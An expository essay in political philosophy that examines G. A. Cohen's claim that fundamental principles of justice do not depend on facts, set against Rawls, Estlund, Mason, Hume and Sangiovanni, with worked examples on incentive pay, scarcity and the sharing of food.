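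The talented also determine how unequal the result is. Let w be the least that each of them will accept for the higher output, so that everyone else gets 270 − w. The others gain as long as 270 − w is more than 100, so the difference principle supports meeting any demand below 170. It selects 140 for the talented and 130 for everyone else if the talented will settle for 140, but 165 and 105 if they hold out for 165.

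### Cohen on incentives

Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, begins with a tax cut from March 1988, when Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's chancellor, lowered Britain's top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Supporters of such cuts argued that inequalities are just when they make the worst-off better off, and that lower taxes on talented people do this by leading them to produce more. Left-wing liberals such as Rawls accept the first claim but deny that the vast inequalities of Britain or America actually help the poor. They tend to agree that those inequalities would be just if they did.

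Cohen grants that high pay at the top benefits the poor, but he thinks this is true only because the better-off would in effect go on strike without it, which is a constraint "that they could remove". He accepts the difference principle but argues that talented people who were fully committed to it would not need the extra pay, because they would see that working for 135 does more for the worst-off than working for 160. He concludes that if they insist on 160, they place themselves outside the community that upholds the principle. He doesn't object to extra pay for especially unpleasant work, because such pay need not leave anyone better off overall.

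An unequal structure can have the same effect as an unequal attitude. Suppose a public health service gives better treatment to patients who pay high fees, and uses some of the money to improve everyone's care. Poor patients gain, but only because other people are already rich enough to pay the fees, and the argument doesn't show that the poor also benefit from that inequality in wealth. Cohen conjectures that inequalities look harmless to the worst-off only when we take such structures or attitudes for granted. He thinks that the further back we trace the causes of our present options, the more possibilities we find that people closed off by their own choices.

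Kofman finds a double standard in Rawls. Rawls wrote equal liberty into his principles partly because he thought a society benefits when its citizens declare publicly, once and for all, that they want it regardless of calculations about happiness. Kofman points out that Rawls never quite explains why a society could not benefit in the same way from declaring that everyone should work according to their ability without expecting more than equal pay.

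Rawls treats the two cases differently because his principles of justice apply to the basic structure of society. *What Is the Point of Justice?* (Mason 2012) sets out the argument. Even if everyone acts fairly, the combined effect of many separate transactions can undermine a fair distribution, and no rule that we could reasonably expect individuals to follow would prevent this. So institutions should keep the distribution fair, and people should be free to choose within them.

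Mason doubts that this exempts personal conduct from principles of justice. For example, the principle that institutions should treat people as equals could also apply to how people treat one another, without demanding too much of them. The argument also applies rather poorly to the talented group. A surgeon could not be expected to track how each of her purchases affects the distribution of income, but she can know without doing so that she would be willing to work for less.

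### Principles of justice and rules of regulation

If the talented will not change their minds, the society may still do well to pay them 160, since the others then get 110 instead of 100. Holbo (2009), in *"Rescuing Justice and Equality" vs. Rescuing Wall Street*, explains Cohen's view of such payments with the example of a policy of paying off kidnappers, which we might call prudent but wouldn't call just.

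Cohen's later book develops this into a distinction between principles of justice and rules of regulation. Borrowing from Nozick, Cohen describes a rule of regulation as "a device for having certain effects" (quoted in Mandle). Estlund stresses that we choose rules of regulation and need reasons for choosing one over another. Principles of justice are among those reasons, and we do not choose them. Other reasons include efficiency, stability and publicity, which is roughly people's ability to know what the rules are and whether others follow them. Cohen charges that Rawls's parties weigh all these considerations together, as anyone choosing rules should, and that Rawls then mistakes the result for justice itself.

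Mandle adds that a principle can depend on facts without being a rule of regulation. The principle that we should keep our promises may depend on facts, for instance, but a person can believe it without having adopted it as a means to some end.

Cohen illustrates the distinction with stepped taxes like Britain's council tax. Suppose a property tax is $1,000 a year for homes worth up to $200,000 and $1,500 for homes worth more than that, up to $300,000. The owner of a $200,001 home pays $500 more than the owner of a $200,000 home, and the same as the owner of a $300,000 home. A finer scale would be fairer but might cost a great deal to run. The parties in the original position would accept the steps if they could put the savings to better use. Cohen concludes that they would be trading justice for efficiency.

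Estlund replies that the original position mostly leaves tax rates to legislators. On Rawls's view, a tax is just if the legislators who set it are duly trying to keep the basic structure in line with the principles of justice. Cohen might object that this could make it just to tax the poor at a higher rate than the rich. Estlund thinks Rawls can answer that no such tax is remotely likely to satisfy the difference principle, but he admits that some people will still find certain rates unfair, whatever their wider effects. The owner of the $200,001 home, for example, might agree that the legislators did nothing wrong and still think she pays too much compared with her neighbor.

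Cohen's other main example, which he calls differential care, concerns public compensation for storm damage. If the government pays for all repairs, some homeowners will stop protecting their homes, which is unfair to those who keep protecting theirs at their own expense. In Estlund's simplified version, a second scheme makes everyone who claims compensation pay the first $200. This encourages people to take care, but only crudely. Suppose storm shutters cost $150 a year and prevent all damage. An owner without shutters who has a 50% chance of damage expects to pay $100, so she still saves money by not buying them. If the chance were 90%, she would expect to pay $180 and would save money by buying them. Under a third scheme, the government would investigate how careful each owner had been and pay accordingly, at great expense.

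Cohen thinks that the third scheme is the most just but that the parties would choose the second because it is cheaper. Estlund suspects that Cohen is assuming luck egalitarianism, the view that unequal outcomes are just only if they reflect things people are responsible for. Rawls doesn't accept that view, so Cohen can't use it against him without arguing for it.

Cohen might be claiming only that expense has nothing to do with justice. He argues that distributive justice is at least partly about how people's shares compare. Total cost is not about that, so giving weight to cost must depart from justice in one way. Estlund compares this to arguing that pumpkin pie departs in one way from being a pie, because a crust is part of what makes something a pie and pumpkin contains no crust. A standard of justice can compare people's shares and also take account of cost.

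Estlund is right that Cohen's argument is invalid, but the example may still have some force without the argument. A careful homeowner who learns that investigations would cost too much has a good reason to put up with the $200 rule. She could add that it is still unfair for her careless neighbor to do as well as she does. A Rawlsian would say that she has no complaint of justice once we consider everybody's interests, including those of the people who would have to pay for the investigators. The example doesn't show which of them is right.

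Estlund also points out that Rawls isn't looking for the best rules for any actual society. Rawls's parties assume that everyone will comply, so the principles they choose might work badly where many people don't. But Estlund accepts that this doesn't answer Cohen's main point, because people choosing rules for an unusually obedient society would still care about cost and stability.

The distinction also causes trouble for Cohen's criticism of incentives. Cohen argued that, to be consistent, Rawls must apply the difference principle to people's own choices about work. Johannsen argues in a separate paper that Rawls need not do this if the difference principle is only a rule of regulation. Cohen would then have to appeal to a deeper principle, perhaps one of equality, to criticize the demand for 160. Johannsen thinks this would work, because principles of justice that are ultimate in Cohen's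 sense apply to personal choice.

### What principles of justice are for

Mason traces the disagreement to different views about the purpose of principles of justice. Rawls thinks they are for governing a society, so he counts it in a principle's favor if people can use it to design institutions without needing a lot of information that is hard to get. Cohen thinks they are accounts of what justice is, which need not have a practical purpose and may be useless as guides to policy.

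Mason grants Cohen's thesis for the sake of argument but thinks facts can support a principle in a way the thesis doesn't cover. Suppose a principle of justice is adequate only if some set of institutions could realize it under the best foreseeable conditions. The fact that institutions could realize it is then part of the case for it. If Cohen asks why this fact matters, the answer is a constraint that any principle of justice must meet because of what such principles are for, and this constraint is not itself a deeper principle of justice. Mason calls this indirect grounding.

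Cohen could then ask why principles of justice should serve that purpose. One possible answer is that people ought to have workable principles to live by, but that is a further principle, though not necessarily a principle of justice. Another is that "justice" just means a standard suited to governing a society, in which case Cohen can drop the word and ask his question about fairness instead.

Cohen also holds that if we reject a principle only because nobody could carry it out, we still accept a more ultimate one that tells us to carry out the first if we can. In Mason's counterexample, justice may require us to meet everyone's needs when there is plenty for everyone, so that each person can lead a decent life. When there isn't enough, it may require us to help the neediest first, or to bring as many people as possible up to a decent level.

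Suppose a decent life takes 10 units, one person has 2 and three others have 8 each, and we have 6 units to give away. We can bring the neediest person up to 8, or all three of the others up to 10. The principle "Meet everyone's needs" doesn't determine which we should do. Mason concludes that it is no more ultimate than the principle we use in a shortage. Each may be ultimate in its own circumstances.

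The example shows that we don't always reach a deeper principle by imagining away a practical limit. But it is less convincing as a case of two ultimate principles. Someone who helps the three presumably does so because more people will then have decent lives, which is also a reason to meet everyone's needs when we can. Mason replies that a person with a clear grasp of her principles could reasonably deny this connection. That person's view would then be one verdict for plenty and another for shortage, with nothing to explain why they go together.

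Mason adds a second constraint, that principles of justice must not demand too much of people. He finds it in Rawls, who thinks we have a duty to help bring about just arrangements at least when we can do so at little cost to ourselves. Cohen also thinks people may keep part of their lives for their own projects, but he usually describes this as a permission to depart from justice. For Mason, a person who keeps her evenings for her own projects may be doing everything justice requires. He and Cohen could agree about how she may spend her evenings and still disagree about whether a society of people like her would be fully just.

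Mason agrees with Cohen that it makes sense to call an arrangement just but unstable. Still, he thinks a theory of justice may favor stability and publicity when they help to maintain justice over time. If the rules are public, for example, people can see that others are following them and needn't fear being exploited if they do the same. A theory would confuse justice with other values only if it also gave weight to stability or publicity for some other reason. Mason thinks Rawls does this in some of his remarks, but could give them up without changing his view of what principles are for.

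### Bad facts

Estlund separates three easily confused complaints in Cohen's work. Cohen objects to Rawls's reliance on facts as such, without a deeper principle to explain why they matter. He also objects to the use of facts that are irrelevant to justice, such as the cost of investigating homeowners. He suggests, but never develops, a third complaint about bad facts, which consist in moral failings such as people's unjustified selfishness. Cohen's discussion of storm damage mentions the "moral infirmity" of homeowners who exploit other people's care, but he also says that people can take less care without any such fault and that the result would still be unfair.

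The complaint about bad facts could be right even if cost does affect what is just. Imagine a town that could run a clinic open to everyone for $1 million a year. Bigots would attack the building, so the town would have to spend another $1 million a year on guards. A segregated clinic would need no guards. A person might think that the cost of a policy generally affects whether it is just and still deny that this expense makes segregation any more just.

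Estlund considers two replies on Rawls's behalf. The first is that bad facts may happen to make no difference to which principles the parties choose. Cohen would probably reject this, because he rejects the utilitarian's similar defense that slavery never in fact maximizes happiness. Rawls might also say that he has already excluded the bad facts that matter, since he assumes everyone complies with the principles of justice.

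The second reply excludes the demand for 160 only if Cohen is right that the difference principle applies to people's choices about work as well as to institutions. In that case, talented people who hold out for 160 violate the principle, and Rawls can't assume full compliance while treating their refusal to work for less as a fact about human nature. If the principle applies only to institutions, they comply with it fully.

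Cohen's general thesis doesn't require us to keep any facts out of our reasoning, so the complaint about bad facts isn't a narrower version of it. Cohen asks for the principle that makes a fact matter. For example, the bad fact that some people are violent supports having a police force because we ought to protect people from harm. If a theory makes concessions to people's selfishness, his thesis helps us find the principle responsible for them. We can then ask whether that principle is right, which the badness of selfishness doesn't settle.

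Johannsen reconstructs the case for incentives in a way that makes the principles explicit:

- Citizens should achieve an equal distribution in their society.
- It isn't feasible to do so without making everyone worse off.
- Citizens should promote the interests of those who live in their society.
- Therefore, citizens should permit only necessary inequalities, meaning those that work to everyone's benefit.

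On this account, the principle of equality still applies, and feasibility affects only how we put it into practice. The concession to the talented comes from the principle that citizens should promote people's interests, which seems unobjectionable.

The premise about feasibility is more doubtful. In the example, paying everyone 135 would be equal and would leave nobody worse off than at 100. The premise is true only if we count the refusal of the talented as a limit on what is feasible. Kofman makes the related point that, for Rawls, a "necessary" inequality can only be whatever it takes to get talented people to offer their services. Everyone else can reasonably treat the refusal as a limit, since they can't change it. But the argument is also about what the talented, as citizens, should do, so they can hardly use their own refusal as a premise.

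Johannsen argues that Cohen's thesis also supports pluralism, the view that there are several fundamental principles. If equality were the only one, we would have to prefer two people having 100 each to their having 160 and 110, even though both would have less. A defender of equality could not answer that this choice will never come up, because a fundamental principle has to hold whatever the facts are. Similarly, a utilitarian could not use evidence that slavery makes people unhappy to answer the objection that greater happiness would not be a good reason for slavery.

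Johannsen's solution is to treat equality and happiness as two principles among several. We can then say that leveling everyone down to 100 would be fair but far too inefficient, and that slavery would be far too unfair however much happiness it produced. This is a good argument against anyone who holds a single principle but can't accept all its consequences. It doesn't refute a utilitarian who would accept slavery in the imaginary case, though Johannsen guesses that few people would accept everything a single principle implies.

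### Whether selfishness limits what justice requires

People often object to socialism on the grounds that human beings are too selfish for it. Many socialists answer that people are not so selfish by nature. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, grants that people may be that selfish but denies that this affects what justice requires. He accepts that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. But he thinks a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. In this sense, people can do many things that they can't bring themselves to do.

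Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his garbage by the side of the road because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the dump. He has no phobia or compulsion, and nobody would think his selfishness releases him from his duty. If Nina makes the same plea, then Kim, and eventually the whole human race, each plea is still as weak as Bill's. It doesn't become stronger because others can make it too.

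Estlund applies this to an imaginary economy devised by Joseph Carens, in which people earn as much as they can before tax and the tax system then makes their incomes equal. In the example of the two groups, this would give everyone 135. If people will never work that way, a society should not set up such a system. Estlund compares this to the case of Professor Procrastinate, who is asked to review a book but will never write the review if he accepts. Perhaps he ought to decline, but he still has a duty to both accept the review and write it. In the same way, a society might still have a duty to both set up Carens's system and comply with it.

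Critics of Carens complained that his system would condemn a composer whose music nobody buys. It would also seem to forbid reading bedtime stories to your children if you could be earning money instead. Estlund accepts that a duty to earn as much as possible may be too demanding, but he thinks the reason must be that music and family life are worth some loss to the common good, not that people can't help caring about them. If a motive could cancel a duty just by being natural, naturally cruel people would have no duty to be less cruel.

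Being unable to bring oneself to act may still be an excuse. Suppose a woman could save someone's life by crossing a glass bridge over a canyon, but is too frightened to do it. Estlund thinks her fear makes her less blameworthy, though she still ought to cross. It would be a much weaker excuse if she would have crossed to save a cat. He contrasts her with a doctor who can't bring himself to work four more hours a week to help a dozen patients, but would do it if he were paid slightly more, and more than others get. Estlund thinks it is far from clear that the doctor has even an excuse.

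In *The Relevance of Human Nature* (2015), Southwood argues that Estlund's objection fails, but that its failure suggests another way for him to defend his conclusion. Estlund's account of ability is one weak point. Moen (2022), in *How Do You Like Your Justice, Bent or Unbent?*, reports David Wiens's argument that if Bill is unable to bring himself to deal with his garbage, then by Estlund's own standard justice can't require him to. Estlund would answer that Bill would succeed if he tried and didn't give up. This seems right about ordinary selfishness, but it would also imply that a severe addict can stop, and Estlund sets such cases aside. His point about the line of people behind Bill doesn't depend on who is right about ability, because an inability that cancels one person's duty does so however rare it is.

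Moen suspects that much of the dispute is about the word "justice". A Rawlsian could agree with Estlund that Bill behaves badly and that society should penalize him. The Rawlsian uses "justice" for a standard that a society can realistically aim at, while Estlund uses it for a standard that people may never meet. Moen argues that a critic would have to challenge Rawls's reasons for wanting a realistic standard in order to show that he is mistaken.

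### Strains of commitment and stability

Two of Rawls's reasons are stability and what he calls the strains of commitment, the difficulty people would have living by the principles the parties agree to. Moen adds that Rawls wants his principles to give real societies a long-term target. Without one, people might pursue small improvements that prevent larger ones. If it turned out that a society's members could never bring themselves to comply with the principles, Rawls would revise them.

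Estlund tests this approach by imagining that talented people by nature resent anyone who is as well off as they are but less able, and that their resentment would undermine any society that ignored it. Other things being equal, the parties should then reject principles that fail to give talented people more, and on Rawls's theory the resulting society would be perfectly just. Estlund accepts that there might be important reasons to accommodate the resentment, but he finds it hard to believe that doing so would be part of perfect justice.

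Rawls might reply that the strains of commitment concern only people's fundamental interests as free and equal citizens, which don't include feeling superior. Estlund notes that some of Rawls's later work suggests this view. But if scientists had established that the resentment exists, it is unclear how Rawls could withhold that fact from the parties, who have to promise in good faith that people will comply.

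Racism raises a similar problem. If most members of a society would resist equal civil rights whatever the government did, those rights would not be a realistic target. Moen suggests that Rawls could limit his theory to liberal democracies, where presumably such attitudes are not widespread, but the theory would then offer little guidance about justice anywhere else. Moen also doubts that principles can serve as targets at all. We could hardly be confident that we had adjusted a principle by the right amount for a large society to aim at, and progress towards it would be hard to measure.

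Rawls's case is stronger when nothing is wrong with the motive. Plato thought that in a just city some parents would give up their infants for the community to raise. Most parents could not bring themselves to do this, and a city that depended on it would probably be unstable. But the parents' attachment, unlike resentment, is also good in itself, which gives us a separate reason to reject Plato's arrangement.

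### Fixed, costly and unwilled motives

If the talented refuse to work for less than 160, we can't tell why from the refusal alone. Suppose first that they have no choice, because they must spend 50 of what they receive on things the work requires, perhaps equipment and help at home. They are then left with 110, the same as everybody else, so there is no inequality to justify.

Suppose instead that they could do the work for less, but that the longer hours are a real burden, which 10 units of income would offset. Pay of 140 for the talented and 130 for the others would leave everyone equally well off overall. Cohen doesn't object to extra pay of this kind, and Rawls and Mason could defend it by arguing that justice shouldn't demand too much of anyone. But that argument doesn't justify the remaining 20 units.

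If the work is no harder than anyone else's, the talented are simply unwilling to do it for 135. One way to find out whether it is harder is to imagine raising everyone's pay. A doctor whose hours are a burden might work them for 160 even if the receptionist also got 160. A doctor who would then want 185 cares about earning more than the receptionist.

Motives also differ in how hard they are to change. Estlund reports that Carens thought people might come to work hard for equal pay if they grew up in a society that encouraged it. Other motives might change only through methods that would themselves be wrong, such as Estlund's example of locking up bigots to "reeducate" them. He says we shouldn't do this even if it worked, but that a society full of bigotry would still not be just. It would need rules that took the bigotry into account, such as a rule that funds guards at the clinic.

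A motive might also be completely fixed. If no upbringing or argument could lead talented people to work for less than 160, their society would have a permanent reason to pay them 160, since everyone else would otherwise get only 100. It might also have less reason to blame them. But if the work were no burden to them, the others would still get 25 less than if the talented were willing to work for equal pay.

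## Scarcity and the present state of the world

Talented people who hold out for 160 could change the facts by changing their minds, but people can't make a poor harvest larger that way. Scarcity therefore looks like a better candidate for a fact that principles of justice must take as given. Hume and Rawls both thought that without scarcity, people would have no occasion for justice.

### The circumstances of justice

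In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume changes one feature of human life at a time and asks what would become of justice. He first supposes that nature supplies everything anyone could want, without work. Nobody would claim things as their own, since a person who lost something could take another just as good. People already treat air this way. Hume adds that some countries have had property in water but not in land, because they had more land than anyone could use and very little water.

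Next he supposes that our needs stay the same but everyone cares as much about others as about themselves. Such people would have no use for promises or boundary stones. Families come close to this, and religious enthusiasts have often tried to hold their goods in common, but they went back to private property when their selfishness returned.

Hume thinks the opposite extremes suspend justice too. Shipwrecked sailors may take whatever will save them, regardless of who owned it, and a decent person among ruffians can only look to her own defense. Ordinary life lies between the extremes. We favor ourselves and our friends, and nature gives us little freely, but we can get a great deal from it by working. Rules of property are useful in that position, and Hume thinks this usefulness is the only source of their merit.

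Rawls says that he adds nothing essential to Hume, but he puts less weight on selfishness. Saints devoted to different ideals can be as irreconcilably opposed as anyone else, and only an association of saints who shared one ideal would have no disputes about justice. Even a shared ideal might not prevent disputes. In a comment under Mandle's post, Bertram imagines people who all aim to drink as much beer as possible. They still need a way to divide the beer, although they agree completely about what is worth having.

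Other constructivists assume fewer facts. In Ronzoni and Valentini's account, Onora O'Neill assumes only that several imperfectly rational agents interact and depend on one another. She asks which principles all of them could adopt together, and rejects deception and coercion because the victims can't act on the same principle as the person who deceives or coerces them. Her argument doesn't depend on scarcity, since people can be deceived even when resources are plentiful.

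### Three roles for scarcity

When Rawls ties justice to scarcity, he could have any of several relations in mind. They have different consequences for Cohen's argument.

| Role of scarcity | If scarcity ended | What Cohen's argument implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ground: scarcity helps to make the principle correct | The principle would lose some of its support | A deeper principle, which does not depend on scarcity, explains why scarcity supports this one |
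| Condition of application: the principle has something to govern only where goods are scarce | The principle would still be correct, but nobody could follow it or break it | The principle may itself be free of facts |
| Variable: what the principle requires depends on how much there is | The same principle would require something else | The principle may itself be free of facts |

Hume treats scarcity as one reason for the rules of property. If Cohen asked him why scarcity supports those rules, he would answer that they are useful to society when goods are scarce. That answer relies on a principle about what benefits society, which does not itself depend on scarcity. In a golden age of abundance, the same principle would still hold but would no longer support rules of property.

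Hume himself, however, argues in *Justice and Property*, an extract from his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, that a change in people's temper and circumstances would entirely alter their duties. He infers that the sense of justice can't be founded on relations of ideas that are "eternal, immutable, and universally obligatory". But a single unchanging principle could require property in eighteenth-century Scotland and none in the golden age.

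Cohen prefers to treat scarcity as a condition of application. Mandle reports that Cohen separates the question of what justice is from the questions of when justice is possible or necessary and when questions of justice arise. Mason notes that Cohen does not count a principle as fact-sensitive just because facts determine whether it applies, and thinks that Miller and Pogge misunderstood Cohen about this. Rawls's comparison with courage fits Cohen's view well, because nobody could be courageous in a world without danger, but the lack of danger would not change what courage is.

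Mandle is not persuaded, and responds by changing one of Cohen's examples. In the original, manna falls from heaven and people share it equally. Then an extra piece lands on Jane's plot, and she can destroy it but can't move it. She destroys it because she thinks it unfair to have more than the others, and Cohen calls her "a remarkably just person". Mandle instead supposes that everyone lives in complete isolation and that Jane somehow learns she has received more. In this case, he thinks it would be foolish of her to destroy the extra manna, because principles of justice give people no reasons to act unless they can at least interact.

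Mandle is probably right about Jane, but his example doesn't threaten Cohen's thesis about facts and principles. Cohen could restrict his principle to people who can interact, and it would still depend on no facts. The example does challenge Cohen's luck egalitarianism, which seems to imply that an unchosen inequality is unfair however isolated the people are.

Rawls comes close to Cohen when he lists the conceptions the parties may choose from. He leaves out any conception that assigns different principles to different circumstances, partly because it is natural to ask what underlying principle determines the assignments. He writes that it is "really this unconditional principle that defines the conception". Yet he later says that first principles, being unconditional, always hold "under the circumstances of justice", and the same question applies to this qualification. If his two principles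 apply under moderate scarcity, something should explain why they do and what applies under plenty.

### Sharing between two people

Suppose two people need 6 and 4 units of food. Their rule is that each gets what they need if there is enough, and otherwise they share the food in proportion to need. If a person needs n units and the stock is S units, that person gets n × S/10 when S is below 10, and n otherwise.

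| Stock | Person who needs 6 | Person who needs 4 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The same rule produces different shares from row to row because scarcity varies. Someone who knew only the first row might wrongly conclude that the rule was "3 for one and 2 for the other". In the last row, the rule leaves 10 units unassigned. The two people never had a principle for dividing a surplus, and until now they had no way of noticing. The surplus doesn't refute the rule or remove its support.

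They might divide the extra food equally, for totals of 11 and 9. They might keep dividing in proportion to need, for totals of 12 and 8, or make the totals equal at 10 each. All three options fit how they shared a stock of 10 or less, so two people could share food amicably for years and disagree as soon as they had a good harvest.

Cohen's questioning can help here. If they shared in proportion because each person should have the same fraction of what they need, that reason still applies when the stock is above 10, and it supports 12 and 8. If they did so because hardship should fall evenly, that reason no longer applies once nobody is short of food.

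A stock of 20 still falls short of Hume's abundance. Rawls defines moderate scarcity by the demands people make, which may go well beyond their needs. If each person would like 15 units, their claims compete until the stock reaches 30. Between 10 and 30, nobody is in need but the circumstances of justice still exist, and a theory of justice that dealt only with needs would not address these competing claims.

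At the other extreme, the rule does give an answer, but a terrible one. Suppose the first person will die with less than 4 units and the second with less than 3. If they receive 3 and 2, both die, although the stock of 5 could save either one. Hume would say that such an emergency suspends the strict laws of justice. But he also asks whether anyone would regard an equal division of bread in a famine as criminal, even if people carried it out by force, and he clearly expects the answer no. The famine suspends the rules of property, but who should get the bread remains an unusually urgent question of fairness.

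Cohen reasoned from scarcity in his own politics. According to New Left Review's *The evolution of Cohen's political position has taken a turn*, he came to think that the environmental crisis would force total consumption down, and that socialists therefore needed a political morality that presumes scarcity will persist for the foreseeable future. This is consistent with his thesis. People who expect stocks of between 5 and 10 have good reason to work out how to share them and put off the question of surplus, as long as they don't treat the result as a complete account of fairness.

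Hume and Rawls also include rough equality of power among the circumstances of justice, and this is much harder to accept as a limit on who has claims. Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to resist us. He thinks we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and he compares this to our relation to animals. He adds that Europeans imagined themselves in this position towards the "Indians" and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

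In the example, suppose the person who needs 4 becomes strong enough to take the whole stock of 10, while the other person still needs 6. Hume would deny her a claim of justice because rules of justice would be useless between such unequal parties, but they would be useless only to the stronger one. A principle about what benefits everybody would support her claim more strongly than before, since she has no other protection.

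### Why Rawls hides particular facts

Beyond the circumstances of justice, Rawls's parties know no particular facts about their society, such as who owns what or which institutions exist.

Rawls warns in a footnote that we can't "take various contingencies as known and individual preferences as given" and expect a theory of bargaining to tell us what is fair. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had used game theory to divide playing time fairly between two musicians, Matthew and Luke. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to the noise. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls applies the same method to a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing and a violinist who plays sonatas, and finds that the drummer may play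 whenever he likes.

The veil of ignorance removes these threats, because a party who doesn't know whether he is the drummer can't demand extra evenings for drummers. It also makes unanimity possible. Fully informed people would agree on only a few obvious cases, and Rawls thinks a conception of justice based on those would be weak and trivial.

He sees no similar reason to hide general facts. Principles have to suit the kind of cooperation they will regulate, and knowing the laws of economics doesn't help any party favor himself.

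Ignorance doesn't always make the parties impartial, however. They don't know which generation they belong to, but they do know they are all contemporaries. They could therefore agree that nobody has to save for posterity, since their agreement can't change whether earlier generations saved. To prevent this, Rawls assumes that they care about their descendants and requires them to choose a principle they would want earlier generations to have followed.

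General and particular facts are also harder to separate than they seem, since a general truth about how people behave may hold only because of a particular history. If a country had barred women from the professions for two centuries, its psychologists might truthfully report that women there seldom want to be surgeons. The report names nobody and has the form of a general fact, but anyone who treats it as a law of human nature lets the old exclusion influence their reasoning. Rawls could reply that it isn't a law, since it describes one society, and that the parties should learn only how people's ambitions respond to their opportunities. That reply seems right, but it requires somebody to find out what causes a regularity before admitting it.

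Cohen's thesis gives no help with this sorting, because he would ask the same question about a particular fact as about a general one.

### Principles that depend on practices

Nobody disputes that existing institutions matter when people put principles into effect. In *Justice and the Priority of Politics to Morality* (2007), Andrea Sangiovanni observes that the policies that best realize justice in Corsica will differ from those that do so in Poland. He goes further with his practice-dependence thesis, which holds that the content, scope and justification of a conception of justice all depend on the structure of the practices it is supposed to govern.

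In *Recover it from the facts as we know them*, Jubb (2016) explains how Sangiovanni uses the idea. Fellow citizens maintain a legal system that protects each of them from attack and makes secure ownership possible. Sangiovanni thinks that because they do this for one another, they owe one another an equal share, which they don't owe to people who live under other states. His opponents agree that all human beings matter equally, but they see states as, at most, a useful means of distributing goods evenly across the world. They think a border may affect how best to deliver what people owe each other, but doesn't help determine what people owe.

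Miriam Ronzoni makes a similar argument against Cohen's socialism. Cohen defended it by describing a camping trip on which people serve one another because someone needs the service, not for what they will get in return. Ronzoni objects that a camping trip is short and voluntary, and that the campers all want much the same thing. Family life lasts for decades, is hard to leave and contains deeper conflicts, so family members need some protection from each other's demands. Norms of sharing that suit a camping trip may be oppressive in a family, and more so in a whole society.

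If the two people with needs of 6 and 4 are sister and brother, dividing a stock of 10 according to need seems right. If they are merchants who each paid for half of it, 5 each is at least plausible, though it leaves one of them short. The stock and the needs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the relationship between the two people.

Cohen would ask why it does. Jubb thinks any competent practice-dependent theorist can answer by citing a general principle, such as reciprocity, whose demands vary with the relationship, and he therefore considers Cohen's requirement empty. If this is how the theory works, practices are among the facts that deep principles apply to, and Sangiovanni can accept everything Cohen says about grounds. They would still disagree about whether the correct deep principle is, for example, reciprocity, which treats citizens and foreigners differently,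 or luck egalitarianism, which applies regardless of borders.

Sangiovanni himself describes a more worrying objection. Existing practices are often accidents of history or the results of past injustice, and it seems perverse to let them shape the standards we judge them by. Jubb replies that practice-dependent theorists have several ways of criticizing a practice. Sangiovanni holds that no institution can be just if it survives only by systematic coercion, because its terms must at least be justifiable to everyone who takes part. Theorists can also criticize a practice for violating its own ideals, as American law did when it proclaimed equality and enforced racial hierarchy. And they can judge a smaller practice by the standards of a larger one, so the rules of international cooperation might limit what a sovereign state may do.

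These replies work best against practices that are brutal or inconsistent. A stable hierarchy is a harder case when it openly professes inequality and its members mostly accept it. The ban on pure coercion may condemn such a hierarchy, but that ban is a general moral requirement and does not derive from the practice. *Out of Practice* (2024) raises a similar doubt, arguing that practice-dependent theories which treat justice as a constraint on politics can't explain how we get enough critical distance from our practices. It proposes that justice is the purpose of politics and no more constrains politics than beauty constrains art.

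Ignoring existing practices doesn't guarantee critical distance from them either. Rossi points out that people's moral intuitions may also be biased towards the status quo, and anyone looking for principles that don't depend on facts has to rely on intuitions. A landowner's son, for example, might find it self-evident that people in every possible world may keep what they inherit.

### Preferences formed under deprivation

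Jubb reports the complaint that practice-dependent theorists suffer from "a kind of adaptive preference formation", fitting their principles to an ugly world when they should demand that it change. The phrase normally describes individuals who stop wanting what they have no hope of getting.

Suppose the person who needs 6 units has lived on 3 for so long that she now asks for only 3. If the two people apply their rule to requests instead of needs, a stock of 5 gives her about 2.1 units and the other person 2.9, when by need she would get 3 and he would get 2. A stock of 10 is just enough to meet both their needs, but if each gets only what they ask for, 3 units appear to be left over even though she is 3 units short.

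Rawls avoids this by comparing people's shares of primary goods without asking how content they are. A person who turns out to want less of these goods, perhaps for religious reasons, need not accept the full share. If the full share is 6, a monk who has chosen to live on 3 can decline the rest, and the woman who has only ever had 3 can find out what having 6 is like.

This protects her share without anyone having to decide whether her present preference is authentic. For other purposes, someone has to decide, and one way is to ask what she would want after living on 6 for a year. That later preference would be better informed than her present one, which is a reason to give it more weight. But the experience might also give her new tastes, and a person who has grown used to 12 may find 8 a hardship, so being used to an amount doesn't show that a person needs it.

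The same difficulty affects Sangiovanni's requirement that institutions be justifiable to everyone who takes part. If the woman says that 3 units are quite enough for someone like her, an institution that gives her 3 seems to meet the requirement. To find that it doesn't, we have to ask what she could accept if she had not spent her life adjusting to it, and we need a view of her interests that doesn't come from the institution to answer that.

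## Facts as evidence about which principles are right

The woman who has lived on 3 units of food for years says that 3 is enough for her. Her history is evidence about her judgment, and it gives other people a reason to rely less on what she says. It doesn't change how much she needs, and it need not be a ground of any principle about sharing food.

A ground of a principle helps make it hold, while evidence for a principle gives people a reason to believe it. Cohen's thesis is about grounds, so even if no fact grounds an ultimate principle, facts may still help people find out which ultimate principles are right.

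### Gravity and the falling ball

Mandle suspects that Cohen's account rules out using judgments about particular cases to support a general principle, which reflective equilibrium allows. In a comment under his post, the philosopher Thomas Hurka replied with a comparison from physics. The law of gravity explains why a ball thrown into the air falls to earth, but we discover that the law is true by seeing that it fits observations, including those of falling balls. The ball's fall is part of our evidence for the law but does not make it true.

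On Hurka's reading, Cohen claims only that nothing deeper explains why an ultimate principle is true, so we can still treat the principle's fit with our judgments about cases as evidence for it. Hurka adds that Rawls found both ideas in the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Rawls called Sidgwick a rational intuitionist, but also thought Sidgwick argued for his principles partly by showing that they cohere with common-sense morality.

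In the same thread, Bertram distinguished what justifies his belief that P from what makes it the case that P. If Mandle, a reliable expert on such matters, had told him that P, that would justify his belief but would not make it the case that P.

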